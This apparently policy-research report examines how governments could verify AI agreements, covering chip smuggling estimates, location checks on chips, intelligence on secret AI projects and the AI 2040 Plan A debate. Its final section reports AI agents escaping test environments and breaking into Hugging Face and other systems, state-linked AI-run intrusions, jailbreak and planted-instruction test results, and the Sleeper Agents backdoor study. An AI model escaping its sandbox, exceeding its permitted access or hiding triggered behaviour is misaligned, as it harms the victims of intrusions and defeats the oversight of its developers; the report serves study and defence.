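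The most striking case closely resembles a nuclear material balance. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. Bloomberg's reporting suggested that the other 50,000 might have gone to China, but this remains an allegation, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) allows for the possibility that none did.

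Epoch AI collected 12 public cases from 2024 and 2025, which involve about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of that. One is Megaspeed. In the other, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment specifically alleges that $510 million worth reached China. A much smaller case, involving 1,776 H100s sold through a company called Hao Global, ended in a plea deal.

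Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways. It scaled up these cases to account for undetected ones, and it separately estimated sales on the Chinese grey market, where reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, selling anywhere from dozens of chips a month to thousands in a single order. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods agree fairly well, but both depend heavily on news reports, and their ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway.

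If the estimate of 660,000 is right, public cases account for about 43 per cent of the smuggled computing power. The share would be 97 per cent at the low end of the range and 18 per cent at the high end. These shares may be too high, because some of the chips in the public cases may never have reached China.

The underlying detection rate is mostly an assumption. Epoch AI used a median of 25 per cent, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 in a footnote, and says the rate cannot be determined from the evidence. Intelligence agencies may know of more cases than the public does, since officials put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

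### How the cases surfaced

The US Commerce Department looks for smuggling through trade and licence records, intelligence reports, company tips, voluntary confessions and checks on foreign buyers, according to an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Officials have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). One arrest can expose years of earlier deals, much as one supplier led investigators to the rest of the Khan network.

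Public records reveal far less. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the Washington research group C4ADS, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts that went through companies without the proper credentials. In trade data, Kondi found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on the way to Hong Kong and China. Their value is about 0.5 per cent of the sum in the Supermicro case. Kondi says her findings almost certainly understate the trade, but they identify buyers and routes, which a statistical estimate cannot do.

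Comparing two countries' trade records can point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap would equal the value of roughly 100,000 chips. Trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods only passing through a country, but those discrepancies would have to be unusually large to explain this gap.

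Much of this evidence exists because nobody in China was trying very hard to hide the trade. Selling the banned chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters, universities publish their contracts, and customs officers record the servers. A government building a secret cluster could stop all three. Epoch AI assumes that about four-fifths of the smuggled chips go through dealers, partly because every known case did, but reporters are least likely to find purchases made without a dealer.

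Smuggling also depends on the export rules. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could sell China two slightly weakened chips, the A800 and H800. Since January 2026, exporters have again been able to apply for licences to sell China some older models, as Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* explains. In November, Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so this stockpile is nearly as large as the central estimate of everything smuggled in two years.

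### Chips made in China

Export records don't track chips that never cross a border. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend chips inside the country. According to Epoch AI, by April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia, at least on paper, as China's largest source of AI computing power.

The stock of Huawei chips in China has to be estimated indirectly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has officially sold China about 400,000 H100-equivalents since 2022. Subtracting that from the official Chinese total of 1.12 million leaves about 700,000, mostly from Huawei and some from the American company AMD. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100-equivalents, less than a twentieth of Nvidia's 2.96 million.

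These figures come from analysts, press reports and company statements, since Huawei does not publish its chip sales as Nvidia publishes its revenue. An outsider who wanted to calculate production directly would need

chips = wafers × processors per wafer × share that work ÷ processors per chip.

To estimate how many AI chips a plant makes, an analyst needs to know its yield, the share of processors that work. Yields are closely guarded secrets and can't be seen from a satellite. In a hypothetical example, a plant finishes 5,000 wafers a month, each a silicon disc printed with 80 processors, and combines two processors in each chip, as in Huawei's Ascend 910C. The plant makes 480,000 chips a year if 20 per cent of the processors work, and 1.2 million if half do. An analyst who knew everything except the yield could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

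Some of Huawei's chips were made outside China. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million processors from TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If all of them went into 910Cs, they would make about a million, equivalent to roughly 750,000 H100s. That is about as much as the whole Huawei and AMD stock in the calculation above, so analysts who attributed every Ascend chip to SMIC would badly overestimate how many chips SMIC can make. The episode is also discouraging for chip accounting, because it happened at TSMC, the one company that everybody proposes to monitor.

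Outsiders can also use records of imported machines and memory to set a ceiling on China's chip production, because its manufacturers still rely on foreign equipment and every AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory. The ceiling will become less useful as China replaces these imports. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards over 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028, though he had an incentive to sound optimistic in that meeting. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on China's computing power as a lower bound because so much of it is hidden.

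Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert factory could not make frontier AI chips today because it would have to be too large and complex to hide. Satellites can therefore monitor every factory capable of making advanced chips, but not every centrifuge plant. Even if outsiders know where China makes its chips, however, they may not know how many it makes.

### Asking a chip where it is

American lawmakers want exported chips to report their own location. The most promising method times a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

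maximum distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

A chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away. A chip moved to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds, and its new owner could delay the reply but not speed it up.

The method is less useful near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, a difference of 1.5 milliseconds, and an ordinary network detour can add more delay than that. Another weakness is that anyone who extracts the secret key can put a cheap device near the server to answer for a chip that is somewhere else, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns.

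The CSET researchers compared timed signals with satellite positioning, physical inspections, video inspections and other methods, and concluded that only timed signals and physical inspections were accurate and secure enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. The researchers still see serious limitations in timed signals and would use inspectors to follow up the leads. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that supports the method, reports that engineers have demonstrated it on H100s.

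US law does not yet require exporters to add location checks to advanced chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to impose that requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0, according to Legis1. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) said that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include it. Tavenner still called it a proposal on 30 October. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

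Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip. A chip in Singapore, for example, might serve an American company or belong to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China, according to Tech Policy Press. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad, which American rules generally allow, and the chips they use would pass the check.

The Act would not affect chips already in China or those made by Huawei. A chip that Huawei sells to a customer in Shenzhen needs no American export licence, and Beijing has no reason to build in a feature that reports to Washington. As China makes more of its own chips, the share of its computing power that location checks could cover will shrink.

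### A significant quantity of chips

No government has defined a significant quantity of chips. One possible definition is the number of H100-equivalents a state would need to break a proposed training limit within a year. The table shows this number, calculated with the same speed assumptions as the earlier figures for hidden data centres, and gives the smuggling estimates in the same units.

| Training limit | H100-equivalents needed | Public smuggling cases | Estimated total smuggled |
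|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 79 | 3,600 times that | 8,300 times |
| 10^25 operations | 790 | 360 times | 830 times |
| 10^27 operations | 79,000 | 3.6 times | 8.3 times |

Under the highest limit, chip accounting works about as well as material accounting at the 8-tonne plutonium plant, where the expected error is ten significant quantities. Under the lower limits, it cannot prove that nobody has enough chips for a violation, though it could still expose large purchases.

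Chips also leave less evidence behind than plutonium or uranium does. North Korea's nuclear waste revealed undeclared reprocessing campaigns, and swabs from a renovated workshop in Tehran still held uranium. Swabbing the floor of an empty data centre would not reveal how many chips had been there or what they had computed. Finding undeclared chips would also prove little, since banks, hospitals and film studios use them too, whereas 8 kilograms of separated plutonium at a private company would be suspicious.

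Hidden chips can lose importance much faster than hidden plutonium. Half of any plutonium-239 a state hides today will remain in 24,000 years. A hidden stock of one million H100-equivalents would have been about 5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, but if the total keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will be less than half a per cent after two years. Old chips also break down and cost more to run than new ones for the same work. If governments tracked every new chip from now on, the chips they had already lost track of would matter less each year in any race for the most powerful model.

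Hidden chips would remain dangerous as algorithms improve. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms triple what developers can get from the same computing power each year. At that rate, two years from now, a million chips hidden today could do what would take nine million now. A state that only wants to reach some fixed, dangerous level of AI ability can therefore keep its old chips and wait, while one that wants to stay at the frontier will have to keep buying or making new ones, which gives outsiders more chances to notice.

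## Human and signals intelligence on secret AI projects

By December 2026 no secret state project to build advanced AI had come to light, so nobody knows how well spies, informants or interception would work against one. The only evidence is expert judgement and modelling. Defectors and intercepted shipments exposed several nuclear programmes, but those programmes needed large workforces, whereas a secret AI project may soon need very few people.

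### Eight ways to look for a secret project

The fullest list of methods comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher imagines an agreement that bans some kinds of AI research and asks how governments could tell whether anybody was still doing it. Only eight of the 28 mechanisms in the list, published in June 2026, are for covert projects. Twelve are for organisations that declare themselves to inspectors, as today's AI companies would have to, five check what monitored chips are doing, and three try to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

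| Mechanism for covert projects | Does it work without the state's consent? |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if they can reach somebody abroad |
| Intelligence on known high-risk targets | Yes |
| Intelligence searches for unknown projects | Yes |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Only with people outside the country |
| International search warrants and inspections | No |
| Leaders telling staff that secret projects are a serious offence | No |
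| Polygraphs and other lie detection | Only on people outside the country |
| Sting operations | Mainly against suppliers and recruiters abroad |

The mechanisms are listed in Scher's rough order of priority. The catalogue does not specify which ones need consent, so the right-hand column is inferred from what each mechanism involves.

Methods that need consent have weaknesses even inside a treaty. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee interviews to guard against interviewer misconduct. If that country is running the secret project, the researcher would be answering questions in front of the government that ordered the secrecy. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever demanded one. The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) give all their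 staff polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further.

A few mechanisms from the other groups would still partly work if a state refused inspection, because they depend on foreign companies. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell the software that engineers use to design advanced chips, and they could watch for suspicious customers. Scher also expects the people running a secret project to test ideas on a small hidden cluster and then want a bigger one for the final training. If they rented it abroad, its owner could check the training code for unpublished methods.

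### Paying and protecting informants

Scher ranks whistleblowers first, and takes as a model the American programme that rewards people who report financial fraud. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties the government collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A closed state would pay no penalties to share, so another government would have to fund the rewards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An engineer who escaped alone would leave relatives behind to face the consequences.

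Rewards and asylum also attract people who have no real information. An Iraqi known as Curveball, who was seeking asylum in Germany, described mobile germ-weapon laboratories that did not exist, and the United States used his story in its case for war. A false report about a secret AI cluster might be even harder to disprove, since a small cluster can be almost anywhere.

American whistleblower protections are meant for people who warn the American authorities. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points to a California law that covers AI company employees who reasonably believe their employer is creating a catastrophic danger, and to a federal bill from May 2025 that would strengthen such protection. An employee who told Beijing about a secret American government project would more likely face espionage charges than be protected.

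### The people who would know

Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier AI research. The estimate could be as low as a few thousand if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, or as high as tens of millions if it includes every software engineer. Tens of thousands is few enough for an intelligence agency to list, but far too many for it to follow.

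Scher also guesses that criminalizing frontier research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. A ban would deter companies and lone academics, who fear prosecution, but not people working on a government's own project, since that government would not prosecute them.

One sign of a secret AI project would be experts disappearing from public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. This method would work less well for AI because so many researchers have already stopped publishing. As IFP recounts, OpenAI published the architecture and training details of its GPT-3 model in 2020, and Google published detailed findings on how models improve with scale in 2022. Companies now disclose very little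 of this, so a scientist who stops publishing has probably just taken a job at one of them.

Signs of a secret project could include several prominent specialists vanishing at once from employers that still claim to employ them, or a company with no products recruiting people who know how to run large training jobs. Scher suggests that financial intelligence could detect hiring and chip rentals, while intercepted communications and conversations with people close to the researchers could show what they were working on. Suppliers' workers who install cooling and replace broken chips are another source. They may talk more freely than the scientists, though they may not know what the machines are for.

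Early research needs so little equipment that suppliers might not notice it. Scher cites a study by Peter Barnett of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers could have found around half of these methods with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 operations. Eight H100s fit in a single server and, at the speeds assumed earlier for hidden data centres, would do that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every such cluster in the world.

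Half of the methods do not necessarily account for half of the progress, however. Engineers in the industry report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Another study that Scher cites found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A secret group with one server could therefore collect promising ideas, but would need far more chips to learn which ones work at scale.

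### When AI does the research

Human intelligence depends on people who know the secret, and AI companies are trying to automate their work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company wants a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. According to IFP, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent in one project on an open problem in AI safety, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 per cent.

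IFP notes that the length of the software tasks AI models can complete appears to be growing exponentially. METR, which tests AI models, extended such trends in a simple forecast in which AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research and development tasks by 2032.

Humans still matter in the process. IFP finds the evidence less clear on "research taste", the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. As of August 2026, independent tests showed no recent speed-up in overall AI progress. But a project can become much harder to infiltrate well before its last human researcher leaves. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that a very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers.

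At the invented leak rate used earlier for nuclear projects, cutting the number of people who know about a project from 500 to ten would lower the chance of a leak within five years from about 92 per cent to about 5 per cent. Even an automated project needs builders, guards and technicians, so more than ten people would be involved, but most of them could believe they worked at an ordinary data centre.

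Scher thinks automating AI research would both hinder and help verification. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, but monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people closely. That advantage matters only where inspectors have access to the chips, so in a closed state automation mostly helps conceal a project. Before automation, a secret project needs both experts and computing power, either of which could expose it, while afterwards it needs only computing power.

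*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human intelligence more important. It predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap, flood the world with disinformation, and may undermine the security of electronic communications. A trusted person inside a project would then be worth more than another thousand intercepted messages. The article also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will carry out secret work. If both arguments are right, agencies will need informants more and find it harder to recruit and meet them.

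### How much computing power could stay hidden

If human sources become less useful, verification depends heavily on how many chips a state could hide. The most detailed attempt to estimate this is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The group, which published a widely read scenario of AI disaster in 2025, now wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It calls *Plan A* a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the plan.

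The plan centres on a deal in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that each side can inspect. In the blog post *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains that the plan treats each government as if it were cheating as hard as it could.

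The plan's worst case is a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. In that case, the plan estimates an 80 per cent chance that China could keep between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Alexander's essay uses 1.5 per cent, slightly above that range. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

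In the version of the story with a covert Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of one per cent of the world's total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. That is still about six times the estimated computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger. The project could complete a training run of 10^27 operations, the highest limit in the treaty proposals, in about two months.

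The range also looks optimistic compared with the smuggling record. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. That was about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the time, more than twice the top of the plan's range. The comparison is rough, because intelligence agencies may know where some of those chips are. The plan also assumes that Washington carries out its policies competently and that inspectors from both countries are stationed in the chip factories, neither of which was true of the export controls.

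Inspectors could not reach any of the computing power in a closed state that refused the deal, so the state would not have to divert any of it. For China, that would be roughly 10 per cent of the computing power acquired worldwide since 2022. Satellites could still find the largest sites. The plan's figure of 1.4 per cent describes what a cheating partner could hide, so it is a poor guide to what a state outside the deal could do.

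### How long a hidden project would take

Alexander writes that, by the plan's calculations, a hidden project would need more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage, mainly because it would have so little computing power. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents go into AI research, so the hidden project has 1/200th of the visible project's computing power.

A simple calculation shows what this conclusion depends on. Suppose that reaching a decisive AI takes as much computing as 100 million H100-equivalents do in one year, and that better algorithms multiply what each chip can achieve by *g* every year. A hidden project with *C* million H100-equivalents then needs *t* years, where

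*C* × (*g*^*t* − 1) ÷ ln *g* = 100.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | With 500,000 H100-equivalents | With 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 years | 67 years |
| 1.5 times | 11 years | 8 years |
| 3 times | 5 years | 4 years |
| 10 times | Under 3 years | About 2 years |

The requirement of 100 million is invented, and a real project would face other obstacles. But once algorithms are improving quickly, tripling the hidden chips saves a year or less, while the rate of improvement changes the timeline by many years. That rate is therefore the most important thing to estimate, and chip accounting can't measure it. IFP thinks training efficiency may now be growing at least tenfold a year.

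Because of this problem, Plan A slows work on algorithms but lets the number of chips grow, on the reasoning that a new algorithm can reach a secret project while new chips in licensed data centres can't. The plan also assumes that the deal can work only for a limited time. Alexander writes that as chips and algorithms improve, an AI that once needed a city-sized data centre might need only the equipment of a university laboratory, and at that point no deal between distrustful governments could work.

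The deal's start date also matters. In the scenario, governments act around 2028 or 2029, about a year before AI can take over programming. If they waited until AI was doing most research, a secret project could begin with a full staff of automated researchers.

### Objections to Plan A

In the debate that followed the release, one critic argued that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make counting chips useless. Another participant answered that about 90 per cent of progress in algorithms depends on scale, so small laboratories are unlikely to make such a discovery. The studies that Scher cites give both positions some support, because many methods start at a small scale but several of the most important ones depend on a large one. The discovery remains possible, but nobody has shown that it is likely.

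The critic wanted governments to forbid researchers from sharing their findings. Plan A instead makes companies publish their research so that no company or government can quietly get ahead, but this also gives any secret project immediate access to breakthroughs. The plan's supporters replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. They also argued that under secrecy, only the US and Chinese governments would have the efficient algorithm. Those two governments are also the best able to build large covert projects, and each could run the algorithm without the other knowing.

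The danger from a hidden cluster also depends on what everyone else is doing. A covert project with 100,000 chips would give a state little advantage in Plan A, where the visible AI industry keeps growing. If governments instead dismantled the chip industry and stopped AI development for decades, the same 100,000 chips might be the most powerful cluster in the world, so a stricter treaty would need better detection.

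Ordinary computers are a smaller worry. The plan estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and personal computers, linked together, which no government could arrange secretly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that the largest successful training run spread across separate locations reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that run used specialised AI chips.

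Under the plan, outsiders are expected to become very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly thanks to reliable lie detectors, which don't exist yet. One defence of the plan is that even without lie detectors, other methods would very probably expose a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, though with less certainty. That seems plausible because a project that big would need hundreds of megawatts with today's chips. It is much less plausible for a project a hundredth of the size.

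*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published online, objects that the plan would let each government shut down the other's AI chips but has no procedure for settling disputes before it comes to that. One of the plan's creators replied that handling disputes case by case would still be better than the present situation. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas warnings about AI would come from a panel of experts who often disagree. Those experts would disagree about evidence such as an intercepted message or a defector's story.

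The critique also warns that monitored data centres would let governments read nearly everything people do with AI. Alexander replies that the rules mostly burden chip factories and data centres, much as drug regulation burdens the makers of controlled medicines, and that AI companies already review some users' conversations. His comparison is fair for the chip rules, but it does not settle what a government could do with access to the conversations. Scher warns that bad actors could use verification methods for political repression. A state that monitored its researchers in the name of a treaty could also more easily catch whistleblowers.

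### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

In a 2026 report on the automation of AI research, IFP recommends that the CIA, the NSA and the FBI direct more of their collection at China's AI industry without waiting for a treaty. The targets would include regulators, laboratory executives, leading researchers, chip companies and the laboratories' computer systems. Analysts from several agencies would share the raw intelligence and warn senior officials if Chinese AI development became an imminent danger or if China broke commitments on managing risk.

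IFP separately recommends that intelligence agencies find out where foreign competitors keep large amounts of computing power and how they use it. The agencies would combine interception and human sources with satellite images, infrared sensors and chip sales records. IFP argues that governments may want an AI agreement before the technology to verify one is ready, and says that barely 50 people in the world work on that technology, by optimistic estimates. Until it is ready, intelligence agencies would have to do much of the checking.

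Chinese officials would find it hard to tell this programme apart from preparation for theft or sabotage. An intruder who can read a laboratory's files to learn whether it is training a dangerous model can usually copy the model too, and may be able to damage it. IFP includes "strategic exploitation targets" in the collection effort, a term it uses elsewhere for companies whose systems give access to thousands of others. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, goes further and calls for an American project to be part of an effort that "disrupts similar projects by adversaries". A Chinese official who had read both documents would have little reason to assume that an American intruder was only gathering information.

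The United States would also be suspicious of foreign spies. IFP expects American companies' model weights to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services as AI takes over research, and wants American agencies to track and mislead spies who try to steal them. Even if a Chinese agent were inside an American laboratory to find out whether its staff still controlled their AI systems, the FBI would treat the agent as a thief.

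Cold War rivals reduced this problem for satellites. As Scher notes, arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 accepted the use of national technical means to check compliance and forbade each side to interfere with them. Negotiators would find it much harder to write a similar rule for an agent with a laboratory password, who could steal what a satellite could only photograph.

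## Detecting dangerous AI use or loss of control from abroad

Outsiders have to judge what a closed state's AI systems are doing, and whether anybody can still stop them, mostly from evidence that crosses its border. Even a complete map of the state's data centres would not show either. Since 2025, outsiders have been able to learn from real cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) broke into computers in several countries. Governments were behind some of these intrusions, but others happened without anybody ordering them.

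### What would cross the border

A state can use a dangerous system on purpose, lose control of one and hide the fact, or lose control without noticing.

| Situation | What might cross the border | What outsiders might take it for |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate use | The attack itself; leaks about plans and orders | Crime, or another state's attack |
| Hidden loss of control | The system's own activity; signs of an emergency | A deliberate attack; repairs or a power cut |
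| Unnoticed loss of control | Only the system's own activity | A deliberate attack, or crime |

Deliberate use involves orders, budgets and people, so informants or intercepted messages could reveal it in advance. But much of it would happen entirely inside the country. If an army let an AI system pick targets during an exercise, foreign sensors would record nothing distinctive.

Officials who discovered that they had lost control of an AI system might shut down machines, disconnect networks and summon specialists, and a foreign intelligence service intercepting their phone calls could learn of it within hours. Satellites would be less useful, because they could show that cooling fans had stopped but not whether the cause was a panicked shutdown or maintenance.

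A government that has not noticed a loss of control will not react to it, so outsiders would have no emergency communications to intercept. They could detect only the system's own activity, and only if it reached their networks. A system that quietly gave a ministry bad advice could do so for years without anyone abroad finding out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI lost control of some of its agents in the summer of 2026. The agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took weeks to understand what had happened. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

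Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during training. A team at OpenAI saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. They repaired the affected system and resumed tests of how well the models could attack computers. By 8 July the agents had reached the internet again. On 10 July they found login details for Hugging Face accounts that had been exposed online, and the next day they ran commands on the company's servers, looking for the answers to their test.

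Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company had used its own AI tools to work that out, but it did not know whose agents they were. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, it could not say which model the agents used, or whether it was a hosted model or an open one that anyone could download. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), attributed the attack to an AI agent but named no operator.

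On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity inside its own network, which the agents were also attacking. Investigators connected this activity to the attack on Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) said in that first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on its own network, but the monitoring flagged it three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

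Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion within about a week. The developer had complete access to the agents and their records, but took 54 days from the first unauthorised internet access to raise a serious alarm. If the agents had belonged to a military laboratory in a closed state, Hugging Face would still have found the intrusion, but it might never have learned where it came from.

Tracing the connections back might not have helped. OpenAI said the models had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, one of them as a relay, so an investigator could have ended up at the account of someone who had nothing to do with the incident.

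At least one other escape reached a foreign government's computers. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December 2026. The public knows about these cases largely because American companies disclosed them. No comparable disclosure from a Chinese developer has appeared, but similar escapes may have happened there without being made public.

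### Intrusions by state-linked groups

Anthropic disclosed the first large AI-run espionage campaign in November 2025. In mid-September it had noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code, and spent about ten days working out what the users were doing. They had targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Some security specialists complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details others would need to check its claims.

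Anthropic could see the campaign because the attackers were its customers and their instructions passed through its computers. The same access has let it observe other governments and armed groups that would never admit an inspector. *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes headlines from September 2026 reporting that Iran had used Anthropic's model to target American warships and that the Houthis in Yemen had tried to use it to build ballistic missiles.

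An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it privately has no such provider watching. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a tool running up to eight agents that spent four days inside Taiwanese government networks in early July 2026. The tool mapped 21 systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The Israeli security firm Dream, whose findings became public in mid-August, found that the tool was built from two freely available agent frameworks but could not determine which AI model it used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not say who was behind it.

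| Incident | Who identified it | Evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Anthropic, the developer | Suspicious use of its service | Seen in mid-September, published two months later |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face, the victim | Unauthorised access to its systems | About a week; ten days to learn the source |
| The same agents inside OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI, the developer | Unusual use of credentials | 54 days after they first got online |
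| Taiwanese government, 2026 | Dream, an outside firm | Analysis of the attackers' tool | About six weeks until publication |

The evidence in all of these discoveries came from the computers of the victim or the developer. Satellites, chip counts and foreign spies played no publicly known part. A closed state's neighbours can only count on having evidence from the victim's computers.

Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use of them. The Taiwanese firm TeamT5 found that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled the volume of their attacks after they began using DeepSeek's models and other open ones for some of the work. If hackers can get what they need from such models, they have little reason to use Anthropic's, where the company can watch them, so the 2025 detection may be hard to repeat.

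Investigators can also infer little about who is using a model from where it was made. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malicious software that sent requests to a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba and hosted by Hugging Face. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence.

### Testing released models

Foreign governments can directly examine the AI models that a state's companies release. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough chips can download a model and test it for as long as they like. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models this way in 2025. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the most secure of the three complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, while the American models tested for comparison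 complied with 8 per cent. When run as an agent, it was also about 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material it was working with.

A rival government has an interest in publicising such faults, but other laboratories can repeat the tests on the same weights. The results help predict what hackers could do with the model, though they do not show how Chinese ministries or the Chinese army use it.

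A model offered only through a website or an app is harder to test. Testers can send it questions, but they cannot inspect its weights, and the company can change the model overnight or give some customers a different version.

Even with the weights, testers can miss dangerous behaviour. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong.

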